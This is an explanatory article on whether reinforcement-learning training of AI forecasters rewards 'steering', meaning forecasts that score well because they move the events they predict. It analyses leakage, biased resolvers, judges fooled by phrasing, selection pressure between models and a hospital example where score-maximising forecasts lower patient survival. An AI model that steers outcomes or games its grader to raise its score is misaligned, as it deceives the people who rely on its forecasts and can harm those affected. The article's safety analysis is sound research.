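# How often forecasting training gives a predictor influence over outcomes, and how much of it teaches steering

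## What it means for a forecast to have a lever on its outcome

Forecasting models are AI systems that estimate the probability that a future event will happen. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. The model answers a question, a program computes a reward based on the answer's accuracy, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more frequent.

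A forecast can turn out accurate because the model read the evidence well or because people saw the forecast and acted on it. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum about oracles (AI systems that only answer questions), describe a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy, and prices go up. A reward for accuracy is the same in either case. Whether training teaches a model to gain accuracy by influencing outcomes depends on how often a forecast made during training can affect the event, and on how the learning algorithm responds when it can.

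### Training on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, use the basic loop. The model receives a question from Polymarket, a market where traders bet on real events, together with news headlines from before a chosen date. It reasons in writing and states a probability p. The record of what happened then supplies the outcome y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The reward is

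R = −(p − y)²

and an update to the model's parameters follows. The squared difference (p − y)² is the Brier score, where lower is better; a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Turtel and colleagues ran this loop on 10,000 Polymarket questions and, in a second set of runs, added 100,000 machine-generated ones. The model met each question once, in date order. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model run its own web searches on 2,113 Polymarket questions and pay it 1 − (p − y)², which adds a constant and ranks forecasts identically.

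The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that an honest probability is the only forecast with the best expected score. The algebra is short. If the event has probability q whatever the model states, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on p, and the first vanishes only at p = q. Suppose a start-up has a 0.8 chance of closing its funding round by the end of June. Stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, stating 0.9 gives 0.17, and stating 1.0 gives 0.20. (The logarithmic score is strictly proper too, and some forecasters train on it, but Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports steadier training with the Brier score, possibly because it cannot exceed 1.)

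The 0.16 is a floor that no amount of skill can lower on the same evidence, because it reflects real uncertainty about the funding round. All of this assumes that q stays fixed. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that earlier work on using such rules for oracles assumed that predictions do not influence the events they concern. If a forecast can push q towards 1, the floor drops, and an honest forecast may no longer earn the best expected score.

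### Two kinds of learner

A policy-gradient learner makes sampled outputs more or less likely according to their rewards. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the update into two parts: the direction in parameter space that makes a given output more likely, and a number for how good the output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Brier rewards of the form −(p − y)² never rise above zero, so the learner subtracts a baseline as a standard of comparison. A common choice is the group baseline, which is the average reward of several sampled attempts, or rollouts, at the same question. Afifi and colleagues sample eight rollouts per question.

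Four rollouts on the start-up question might state 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the round closes, the average reward is −0.075, and the update favours 0.9 most (+0.065 against the baseline), then 0.8 (+0.035). If the round fails, 0.9 does worst (−0.235) and 0.6 does best. Across many such questions, with four successes for every failure, 0.8 does best, averaging +0.015 against the baseline, compared with +0.005 for 0.9. A single outcome can therefore reinforce an overconfident forecast, and updates favour the honest one only on average. The model also gets feedback only on forecasts it actually sampled.

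A value-based learner instead estimates the reward that each possible output would earn and picks the output with the highest estimate. In the textbook account of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each new reward moves the estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards that reward. A forecasting episode has a single reward at the end, so the estimate for "state 0.9 on this question" is the expected reward for stating 0.9. A learner that always picked the highest estimate would never test the alternatives, so designers add exploration, such as a random action some small fraction of the time. One good result for an unusual forecast may not change the learner's behaviour. The learner switches to that forecast all at once, when its estimate exceeds the current highest. Turtel and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues and Thinking Machines all rely mainly on policy gradients, though forecasting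 doesn't require them.

### The intervention test

A forecast has a lever on its outcome if changing the forecast would itself change the probability of the outcome it is scored on. For example, a predictor might give a 0.8 chance that a start-up's funding round will close. The forecast has a lever if stating 0.95 instead, with the start-up, its investors and the week's news exactly the same, would raise or lower the chance of the round closing.

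Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write the relevant quantity as

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the expected outcome for a case with features x when someone sets the prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks a value that an experimenter imposes, as opposed to one the model arrived at by looking at the case. A lever exists where this quantity varies with ŷ. (Effects of this kind are the subject of a research field called performative prediction, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey.)

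The "do" is essential because forecasts and outcomes are correlated even when the forecasts have no influence. A good forecaster gives high probabilities to start-ups that are about to close their rounds, so the rounds with high forecasts would close more often even if nobody saw the forecasts. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) show that comparing outcomes after an expert's high and low predictions cannot separate influence from foresight, since the expert chose the predictions by looking at the cases. They propose assigning predictions by coin flip, so that any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the predictions. Small effects take many coin flips to detect, so a test that finds no effect may have ruled out only strong levers.

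Levers vary in strength and in sign. The influence slope, β, is how far the outcome's probability moves per unit of change in the published forecast. With β = 0.5, raising the start-up forecast from 0.8 to 1.0 would raise the chance of a closed round from 0.8 to 0.9. (The forecast of 0.8 is honest because the event has a 0.8 chance when the model states 0.8, so it remains true even with the lever.) The slope can also be negative. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then spend extra resources on them, so that a prediction of failure improves a pupil's chance of graduating.

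The same question can give a forecast a lever on its outcome in one episode and not in another. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) simulates an oracle that predicts company profits. When the public sees the prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would otherwise have earned 25 therefore earns 32.5 if the oracle publishes 25, and the prediction comes true only if the oracle publishes 43.75. In other episodes nobody sees the prediction, so it has no lever and the same company earns 25 whatever the oracle predicts.

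Steering means giving a forecast that scores well because it moves the outcome. A model can do this without intending to. If its rollouts scatter around 0.8, it will sometimes state 0.95 by chance, and if investors read that forecast and commit enough money to bring about the outcome, training reinforces the forecast like any other that scored well.

### Higher scores that leave the event alone

Several faults in training raise a forecaster's score without giving it a lever, and they are easy to mistake for steering from the scores alone. The best-documented is leakage, which can occur when the questions concern the past and a search turns up the answer. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and found pages that directly revealed the answer for 41% of them. A forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.24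 to 0.10 when it read strongly leaking documents. That gain of 0.14 is nearly as large as the 0.16 floor in the start-up example, so a leak can look like near-perfect control over events. Afifi and colleagues guard against leakage with a blocklist of websites, a date check and a second language model that judges each search result. Such filters still let some material through. In *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting test bed, 137 of 10,000 search results that passed the filter contained facts from after the cutoff.

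Under the intervention test, the forecast has no influence on the outcome. Changing the forecast while leaving the leaked page in place does not change the event, because it has already happened.

In the definition of a lever, "outcome" means the event itself, so errors in grading do not count as levers. Many pipelines use an automated resolver, a program that reads later news and decides whether the event happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) puts the error rate of one such resolver at 4.9%, from four mistakes in 100 questions that a person checked. A wrong label can give a bad forecast a high reward, but the forecast did not cause the error. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a resolver that never sees the forecasts and does not change during training, so its mistakes add noise that the model cannot learn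 to influence. A resolver that read the forecasts and was biased towards them would be a more serious problem, because the model could improve its grade without affecting the event. That problem should be counted separately and fixed in the grading code.

### From episodes to rewarded steering samples

A lever teaches nothing until the model uses it and profits. A rewarded steering sample is one training sample in which the model gave a steering forecast, the forecast moved the outcome, and the score was higher for it. The expected number of them is a product:

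expected rewarded steering samples = N × u × r × s × w

- N is the number of training episodes. One episode is one rollout with its reward, so a question with eight rollouts counts eight times.
- u is the share of episodes whose question is influenceable, meaning that somebody could still change the outcome.
- r is the share of those in which the forecast reaches someone able to act on it in time.
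- s is the probability that the model samples a steering forecast in such an episode.
- w is the probability that the attempt works.

The lever rate, f, is u × r. This is slightly too high because it includes readers who could act on a forecast but would ignore it. Their indifference lowers w instead of f.

No published study has measured all of these factors for a single system. The following inputs are illustrative. Start with 100,000 episodes, of which 1% concern influenceable questions. That leaves 1,000. If 10% of those forecasts reach someone who can act, 100 episodes contain a lever, and f is 0.1%. If the model samples a steering forecast 1% of the time, one of the 100 is an attempt. If attempts work 20% of the time, the result is

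100,000 × 1% × 10% × 1% × 20% = 0.2

expected rewarded steering samples in the entire run. If the attempts are independent, there is roughly an 18% chance of seeing even one.

The 20% is a high estimate for the start-up. Its round already closes in 80% of cases, so an optimistic forecast can change the outcome only in the other 20%, and it changes all of those only if the lever is strong enough to guarantee success. The model also earns a high reward when it states 1.0 and the round would have closed anyway, but in those cases it was just overconfident and lucky.

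The value of s is hard to guess because a model can steer without planning to. How often it gives extreme forecasts depends on details of training that have nothing to do with influence. One algorithm that Turtel and colleagues tested produced a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and a small change to how the algorithm scaled rewards reduced this to 7.9%. Many of those forecasts were presumably sincere and most could not have affected the outcome, so neither figure estimates s. Given how high they are, though, 1% could be far too low where an overconfident forecast is enough to sway readers. The value of s also changes during training. If early attempts at steering are rewarded, the model makes more of them, so the formula describes only the start of training.

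Multiplying averages from different sources is also risky, because each factor should be measured only on the episodes that remain after applying the earlier ones. For example, forecasts may reach 10% of the relevant people overall but 50% of them on influenceable questions, if people ask those questions because they have a decision to make. The expected count would then be 1.0 instead of 0.2.

### Three training regimes

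Resolved-question training uses events whose outcomes were fixed before the model made its forecast. Rubi and Johannes observe that such data contain no examples in which the forecast affects the outcome.

Live-question training asks about events that are still open. In *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model makes its forecasts at 20:00, and at 20:30 the next day a program looks up the results and fills in the rewards. (On average, 35.65% of questions have no retrievable answer by then, and the system discards them, which lowers N.) The outcome could still change for about a day, but the forecasts sit in storage during that time, so r can rise above zero only if someone outside learns of them.

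Deployment retraining updates a model on outcomes observed after people acted on its forecasts. For example, a bank might raise the interest rate for customers with a high predicted risk of default, then retrain the model on who defaulted.

| Training regime | Can the event still change after the forecast? | Factor in the chain that the regime changes |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved-question training | No | u falls to zero |
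| Live-question training | Yes, until the question resolves | u rises above zero; r stays low while forecasts remain inside the training system |
| Deployment retraining | Yes, and users have the forecast in hand | r rises, because forecasts go to people who can act on them |

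## Estimating the lever rate in training on questions already resolved

The lever rate in resolved-question training is zero, and no measurement is needed to establish this, because the outcomes are already fixed. Suppose a start-up closed its funding round in June, and a training run in October asks about the round with news only up to May in the prompt. Whether the model answers 0.1 or 0.95, its forecast can't change the outcome, even if every rollout is published. The share of influenceable questions, u, is therefore zero, and so is the lever rate, whatever r is.

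*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in a proof that its training objective favours honest forecasts. It trains an agent to search old news and forecast the same Polymarket event at several dates before the event resolved. The proof requires that the questions, forecast dates, news archive and outcomes do not depend on the model's policy, but it does not require that rerunning a question could produce a different result. All 16 rollouts for a given question and date are scored against the same already recorded outcome, so a forecast of 0.95 can beat a forecast of 0.8 only by being closer to that outcome.

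### The systems and their sizes

Several published systems train this way. Turtel and colleagues trained on Polymarket contracts that they had collected together with their final outcomes, so the run was a replay, although they describe it as online. They drew each contract's forecast date at random between its opening and scheduled close. They made only one pass over the data because a second led the model to memorise outcomes.

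In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues generated 5,120 training questions from news, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. A separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later articles to determine the outcomes. They generated and resolved all the questions before training started.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the model OpenForecaster on questions with free-text answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. One language model read 248,321 news articles and wrote three candidate questions for each. A second model checked the questions, and about 7% of them, or 52,183, remained. Each answer comes word for word from the article, so the event had already been reported when the question was written. The training data also included 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting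 site Metaculus.

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* is a recipe other developers can run. It takes prediction-market questions from a fixed data file, trains only on events that closed before 20 October 2025, and leaves market prices and outcomes out of the prompt. The default settings use 1,024 questions with 32 forecasts each.

| System | Questions | Rollouts per question | Rollouts in one pass |
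|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket plus generated questions | 110,000 | 4 | 440,000 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 4 | 20,480 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 54,183 | 8 | 433,464 |
| Thinking Machines | 1,024 | 32 | 32,768 |
| Ye and colleagues | 3,965 question-date pairs | 16 | 63,440 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The figure of four rollouts in the first row applies to the runs that used a group baseline. Chandak and colleagues made five passes, which brings their total to about 2.2 million rollouts. Because the lever rate is zero, even that many rollouts produce no rewarded steering samples.

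The size of a training run matters if the lever rate is close to zero but not exactly zero. In the earlier illustration, the model tries a steering forecast in 1% of episodes with a lever and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. At those rates, 500 episodes with levers yield one expected rewarded steering sample. Those 500 episodes are about one in 4,300 of the rollouts in a run of 2.2 million, and about one in 130 in the Thinking Machines recipe, which makes two passes. A few mislabelled open questions that would be harmless in a small run could therefore matter in a large one.

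### Checking that a pipeline qualifies

For every question, the check is whether the event was settled before the training system generated the rollout, because a rollout can't influence an outcome that is already fixed. The forecast date in the prompt can't show this, because it precedes the outcome in every forecasting pipeline. The model's knowledge cutoff can't show it either, because it only indicates which outcomes the model may have memorized. Chandak and colleagues train on questions that resolved between January 2024 and April 2025. Their starting model, Qwen3, has no official cutoff, and when prompted for one it usually outputs October 2023 or June 2024, so it may have memorized some of the results. A memorized answer inflates the score just as a leaked web page does, but the lever rate stays at zero.

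A question that was still open at the time of the rollout fails the check. This can happen when a pipeline stores forecasts and waits for results, or when a developer reuses forecasts that a deployed model gave to customers. Those episodes belong to live-question training or deployment retraining, and the developer has to estimate u and r for them. Of the three checks, this is the only one whose failure can create a lever on the event itself.

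Late reporting, by contrast, is harmless for this purpose. News articles sometimes describe events from weeks earlier, and Chandak and colleagues didn't take extra steps to correct the dates in their training set. In these cases the true date is earlier than the recorded one, so the outcome is just as fixed. Late reporting does make the question easier, since the news the model is allowed to read could already contain the answer.

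A question can pass the check even if an earlier version of the model influenced its outcome. Suppose the earlier version published a forecast of 0.95 for the start-up, and investors responded. With an influence slope of 0.5, that forecast raised the chance of a closed round from 0.8 to 0.875. A new version later trains on the resolved question with fresh rollouts. Those rollouts have no lever, but across many such questions the best-scoring forecast is 0.875, not the 0.8 that the start-up's own prospects justified. Training then teaches the new model to allow for its predecessor's influence. Rubi and Johannes describe a related problem with oracles whose answers stay hidden until the question resolves. If people ask the same question again in other words, the visible answers shape the outcome used to score the hidden one. A developer can avoid training on a predecessor's influence by dropping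 questions on which earlier versions published forecasts.

*Future-as-Label* has the cleanest arrangement because its resolver never sees the forecasts, so they cannot influence how it labels outcomes. The labels can still be wrong. At the 4.9% error rate mentioned earlier, and if "yes" and "no" outcomes are equally likely to be mislabeled, an event with a 0.8 chance would receive a "yes" label 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.951 + 0.2 × 0.049). The model would learn to state 0.77. This bias is worth fixing, but the model cannot exploit it.

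OpenForecaster's free-text questions can't fully meet this condition, because during training a small language model has to judge whether the forecaster's answer matches the correct one, for example whether "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same answer. The forecaster also states a probability q that its answer is right. A correct answer scores 2 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². At full confidence these scores are 2 and −1, so a phrasing that led the model to accept a wrong answer would raise the score by three points. That phrasing would be a lever on the score, but it wouldn't change the event.

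Chandak and colleagues anticipated the problem and used a different judge for evaluation. The two judges agree on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found them accurate in at least 95% of cases. Those averages are reassuring for ordinary answers, but less so for answers that training has pushed towards the mistakes of the judge used in training. For these, the second judge is the better safeguard, because a trick that works on one model may fail on the other.

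A model that can write to the internet during training could also influence the resolver indirectly, by altering a page that the resolver later reads. Ye and colleagues rule this out in practice by letting the model search only stored copies of articles and run code only in a sandbox without network access. Recording all the outcomes before training, as in *Future-as-Label*, protects the labels even if the model can write to the internet.

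**Did the developer choose the questions without regard to the model's outputs?** If the pipeline drops questions on which the model's rollouts disagree, the model's outputs affect which questions count. For example, if half the events in a training set have a 0.95 chance of happening and the other half are coin flips, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0475 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, or about 0.15 overall. If the rollouts disagree mostly on the coin flips, dropping the disputed questions lowers the average towards 0.05 without any improvement in forecasting.

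How much this teaches the model depends on how it is trained. A group baseline compares each rollout only with others on the same question, so an easier mix of questions gives no rollout an advantage. The effect is larger if the developer picks among checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by average score, because a version that causes hard questions to disappear will score higher than one that doesn't. The model could also avoid bad scores by writing nonsense on hard questions if the pipeline discarded invalid answers. Thinking Machines prevents this by giving malformed answers the lowest possible reward.

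In the system described in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), the agent that writes the questions has instructions not to predict, resolve or score them, and not to modify published questions. Denying that agent access to the forecasts would be a stronger safeguard, since it would not rely on the agent following instructions.

Selection can also depend on the outcome without depending on the model. Turtel and colleagues give the example of contracts that ask whether something will happen before a deadline. A dataset of resolved contracts includes those with future deadlines only if the event has already happened, so "yes" is overrepresented. They therefore limited their test set to contracts scheduled to close by the time they built it. A model trained without that restriction might learn to overestimate the probability of such events, although it could not influence any of them.

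### What a lever rate of zero cannot rule out

A pipeline that passes all three checks gives the model no reward for moving events. The main objection is that the model may steer after deployment anyway. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, asks how this could come about when no training gradient passes through a forecast's effect on the world, and lists four pathways:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score.
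- Some selection pressure other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, favours models that steer.
- The model learns from historical data alone and then generalises to a setting where it has influence.
- Developers build powerful models by a process that does not use gradient updates.

None of these requires a single rewarded steering sample in forecasting training, so a count of such samples cannot exclude them.

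In Hudson's example, a hospital's intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A model trained on records from before the policy would learn to predict 0.9 for these patients. After deployment, that forecast triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20% and gives the forecast a poor expected Brier score of 0.65. The best expected score, 0.13, comes from predicting exactly 0.7, because the patient then gets no extra care and dies with probability 0.9. Maximising the score therefore reduces these patients' survival rate from 80% to 10%.

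#### Several goals fit the same history

On the old hospital records, a model that outputs its actual probability estimate and a model that outputs whichever number will score best both give 0.9, so accuracy on past data cannot distinguish them. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several policies fit the training data equally well and differ only in situations the data do not contain.

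Rubi and Johannes work through several such pairs. A model might predict the world as it will be once people have read the forecast, or as it would have been without one. It might try to be accurate when it forecasts, or to have been accurate in hindsight, in which case it would also use later opportunities to make its old forecasts come true. They also consider a question with two self-fulfilling answers, where stating an 80% chance makes the chance 80% and stating 30% makes it 30%. Under the Brier score, the first answer has an expected loss of 0.16 and the second 0.21. A model that maximises its score would choose 80%, while a model that only reports its beliefs has no reason to prefer either.

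Rubi and Johannes are also optimistic that training might favour a model that reports its probability estimates directly over one that maximises its score, because the first is simpler. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximiser must also calculate what to report. With a proper scoring rule and no levers, that calculation always returns the honest answer, so it adds complexity without improving the score. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the preference is. The argument is also weaker for language models than for a predictor trained from scratch, because a language model already knows a good deal about how people react to forecasts before forecasting training begins.

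Generalisation can go wrong without any such goal. Many learners divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, and Ye and colleagues show that this changes the forecast that training favours. With large groups, the weight on each outcome becomes its true probability divided by the sum of a small constant and the spread of scores when that outcome occurs. When a model forecasts 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often for an event with a 0.8 chance, the spread is about 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so training pulls the forecast towards 0.92. In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme, and removing it improved the scores.

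The model has no lever during that training. But if it later publishes a forecast of 0.92 to investors, and the influence slope is 0.5, the chance that the round closes rises from 0.8 to 0.86. The expected Brier score is then 0.124, better than the 0.16 for an honest forecast of 0.8. Overconfidence learned on resolved questions can therefore produce a model's first steering attempts once it has levers, and retraining during deployment could reinforce them.

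#### Internal search

To steer by search, a model would have to compare candidate forecasts by their expected score, taking into account how readers would respond to each, and act on the result. Forecasting models can at least reason about the score. Chandak and colleagues print an example from OpenForecaster's training in which the model writes about the Brier score in its reasoning. Thinking about how a score depends on confidence is still some way from considering how readers will respond. A developer could look for steering in the reasoning text, although its absence there would not prove much.

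#### Selection between models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides the most direct experimental evidence on any of the four pathways. The experiments used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side, each by gradient descent. At regular intervals, a selection step replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, and the procedure randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate.

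In Krueger and colleagues' first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for both is best for the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. That prediction adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance in the next. The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next, so a learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to optimize only the current round's result, so the intended behaviour is to predict zero in the first test and defect in the second.

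Ordinary gradient learners almost always behaved as intended. Under population-based training, learners often did worse in the current round in order to improve later ones, especially with large populations and frequent selection. (The populations in the second test had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners.) One reason is that selection depends on the results of several rounds, even though each learner's own updates do not.

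That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation is partly responsible. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to go with good rewards even though it lowers the current one. To test this, they ran Q-learning, a value-based method, with no selection between learners. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. These runs used a contrived setup with a planted memory of a bad result from defecting and a fixed opening state. Without these, the learner always defected.

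Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user type increased its interest in similar articles and changed how often those users came back. They compared 20 learners with and without selection for accuracy, over 20 trials. The selected learners became accurate sooner and also changed users faster. At equal accuracy, they changed users more than the other learners did only above 60% accuracy, and changed them less at low accuracy. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly competent before selection can favour its influence on users.

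Krueger and colleagues also tried to reduce the unwanted behaviour by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next learner to arrive. In the two simple tests, this reduced it to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. The rotation did not work in the recommender.

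In all of these environments, a learner's outputs could change its later data, so levers were available. The experiments show that selection can favor learners that use such levers even when gradient descent does not, but they don't show that selection produces steering from data without levers. Ye and colleagues choose a checkpoint by its accuracy on other resolved questions, which also provides no levers. The risk arises when a developer keeps the version with the best record in deployment, or when customers make that choice.

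Even then the pressure may be weak. Suppose a developer compares two versions on 200 deployed forecasts each, for questions like the start-up's, and one version fully controls the outcome in 5% of them. Its average Brier score improves by about 0.008 (5% of 0.16). Chance differences between the two averages have a standard deviation of about 0.024, three times the size of that improvement. A developer relying on a few such comparisons would often pick the wrong version. Krueger and colleagues saw the strongest effects with large populations and frequent selection. A company that replaces its model a few times a year is far from those conditions, though a market with many competing forecasters is closer.

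#### Models built in other ways

All the systems in the table learn by gradient updates, so Hudson's fourth pathway does not apply to their forecasting training. According to the guest post that Thinking Machines published with the forecasting company Mantic, the most successful recipe in forecasting tournaments has been an off-the-shelf language model combined with a system that gathers relevant information. To Mantic's knowledge, nobody had explicitly trained those models to forecast. Their lever rate in forecasting training is zero only because there was no such training, so the count misses whatever they learned about influencing people elsewhere, which a full estimate would have to include.

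There is little direct evidence of how strong these pathways are in language-model forecasters. Turtel and colleagues note that *Future-as-Label* did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment. Hudson's experiments use a toy environment and mainly test a remedy, which is to score predictors against one another. In the missing experiment, researchers would train a forecaster only on resolved questions, give it a simulated audience that reacts to its forecasts, and compare its answers with those it gives without an audience.

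## Estimating the lever rate in training on live questions

A live question is still open when the model answers it, so timing alone no longer makes the lever rate zero. Estimating f now requires both the share of influenceable questions (u) and the reach of the forecasts (r). *FutureWorld*, which trains models on questions about the next day, is a convenient case because Han and colleagues describe its daily cycle in enough detail to give N, the number of episodes. The values of u and r are mostly a matter of judgement.

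### A day in FutureWorld

Each day, programs collect upcoming events from 72 websites, and templates turn them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes questions that are unverifiable, trivial or unsafe to release. On an average day, about 2,047 questions reach the last selection step, which drops near-duplicates, balances the subject areas and keeps 500 questions.

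The model answers each of the 500 questions four times and must run at least one Google search each time before it states a probability. When the results come in the next evening, a policy-gradient algorithm updates the model. An average of 35.65% of questions over five observed days drop out, either because the source has not published a result yet or because the event did not take place as planned.

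The rest is arithmetic:

500 × (1 − 0.3565) ≈ 322 resolved questions a day

322 × 8 days ≈ 2,570 questions

2,570 × 4 rollouts ≈ 10,300 rollouts

Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days. If the discard rate from the five observed days held throughout, each model trained on 10,300 rollouts, about a fortieth of the 440,000 in the largest run by Turtel and colleagues. In the earlier illustration, 500 episodes with levers were expected to yield one rewarded steering sample. *FutureWorld* would need a lever rate of 4.9% for each model to reach 500 such episodes in eight days.

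Selecting and discarding questions also affects u. Suppose 20 of the 2,047 candidate questions, or 1%, ask what one person will say or do. If the balancing step keeps all 20, they make up 4% of the final 500. Discarding unresolved questions can lower the share, because people postpone announcements and trips more often than thermometers fail to report. If 25 of the 500 questions concern one person's plans and half of those go unresolved, their share falls from 5% to 3.9% of the remaining questions. A forecast that caused its own event to be postponed would earn no reward, because the question would be discarded.

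### Search queries

Han and colleagues describe no step in which anyone publishes the forecasts. In their published design, a rollout could affect the outside world only through its search queries, which go to Google through a commercial service.

Under a strict reading of the intervention test, this route gives the forecast no lever, because changing the final number from 0.8 to 0.95 with the same queries changes nothing outside the training system. But the training algorithm treats the queries as the model's own actions, so if a query somehow caused an event and the model then confidently forecast it, the update would reinforce both the query and the forecast. Counting the query as part of the forecast is therefore the cautious choice.

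Even so, a query seems unlikely to affect an event. Somebody at the search company would have to read it and act on it, or the outcome would have to depend on search traffic. Some questions do depend on search traffic. *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, mentions a Google engineer accused of using internal data to trade contracts on the company's "Year in Search" rankings. On a question like that, each rollout's searches would add to the total being forecast, but a few searches from four rollouts are negligible next to the traffic behind such a ranking. If the model could send email or post comments, it could more plausibly affect events, because it could contact people directly.

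That leaves the developer's staff, who can presumably read the stored forecasts. An employee might mention a forecast to a friend at the company it concerns, or trade on it. This is unlikely for any given forecast, but it means r is not exactly zero.

### Where the forecast goes

A developer could raise r a great deal without changing the *FutureWorld* cycle by sending the 20:00 forecasts somewhere. The values of r in this table are assumptions for a one-day horizon.

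| Destination of the forecast | Who might act on it | Assumed r |
|---|---|---|
| Private storage | Staff, or someone they tell | 0.001% |
| Public website | The people named in the question, their staff, interested readers | 2% |
| Trades on a prediction market | Other traders, and anyone who follows the price | 10% |
| Message to the decision-maker | The person who controls the outcome | 80% |

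A public website would reach few relevant people in time, because few readers would go through 500 new forecasts every evening, and those who did would have about a day to respond. The 2% means that somebody who could affect the outcome sees the forecast in time on one influenceable question in 50. The rate would be higher for a well-known forecaster and lower for an obscure one. If the site posted its forecasts only after the events had resolved, r would be no higher than with private storage.

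Trading reaches more people but passes on less of the forecast. Suppose a contract trades at 0.80, the model's forecast is 0.95, and the developer's budget is large enough to push the price only to 0.83. Other people see a change of three points instead of fifteen, so the influence slope is a fifth of what it would be if they saw and trusted the forecast. However, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets in the United States, describes them in a proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), as an information source for news media, sports leagues and financial institutions. A trade can therefore influence people who would never visit a forecasting site.

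The effect of a forecast also depends on how much it adds to what people already know. Han and colleagues let their models read prediction-market prices during the search step. A model that only repeats the market price gives readers no new reason to act and has no basis for a trade.

If the forecast goes to the person whose decision it concerns, r is close to 1. A developer who routinely shared forecasts this way and trained on the results would in effect be doing deployment retraining.

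Publishing also raises a question about the four rollouts, since a website normally shows one probability per question. If the developer posts one rollout at random, the other three have no lever, and f is a quarter of u × r. If the developer posts the average, all four have a lever, but each at a quarter of the strength. (All four also share one outcome, which cancels part of what a steering forecast gains over the others.)

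### Which live questions people can influence

The estimate needs a cut-off, because "somebody could still change the outcome" is literally true of almost every question about human affairs. A goalkeeper could let in a goal on purpose, and a public forecast might move any share price very slightly. A question counts as influenceable here if the people who might see the forecast could change the outcome's probability by at least one percentage point before the question resolves, with little effort or expense and without breaking rules. Their willingness to do so affects w, the success rate of steering attempts, not u.

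Weather questions fail this test because nobody who reads a forecast for Dallas can change the temperature there. If the question asks for the station's reading, somebody could change the outcome by warming the thermometer, but that would take deliberate tampering. Most sports questions fail too. *FutureWorld*'s benchmark, a separate daily evaluation with more varied questions than the training set, includes a football match between Shimizu S-Pulse and V-Varen Nagasaki. The players already have strong reasons to win, and losing on purpose could end a career. A single player's next action would be easier to influence than the result of the match.

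Live questions about **official statistics** are nearly as safe as resolved ones when the model forecasts one day ahead. An inflation figure due tomorrow describes prices that people paid weeks ago, so only the statistical agency could still change it. A forecast made a year ahead would be less safe, because firms could still raise their prices in response.

How much a forecast can move **prices** depends on the size of the market. Suppose the question is whether a share will close above its current price, and its daily movements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%. If readers of the forecast buy enough to lift the price by 0.01%, the chance of a higher close rises by about 0.4 percentage points, which is below the cut-off. In a thinly traded share, the same purchases might lift the price by 0.1%, which would raise the chance by about 4 points. So only a few price questions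 pass the test.

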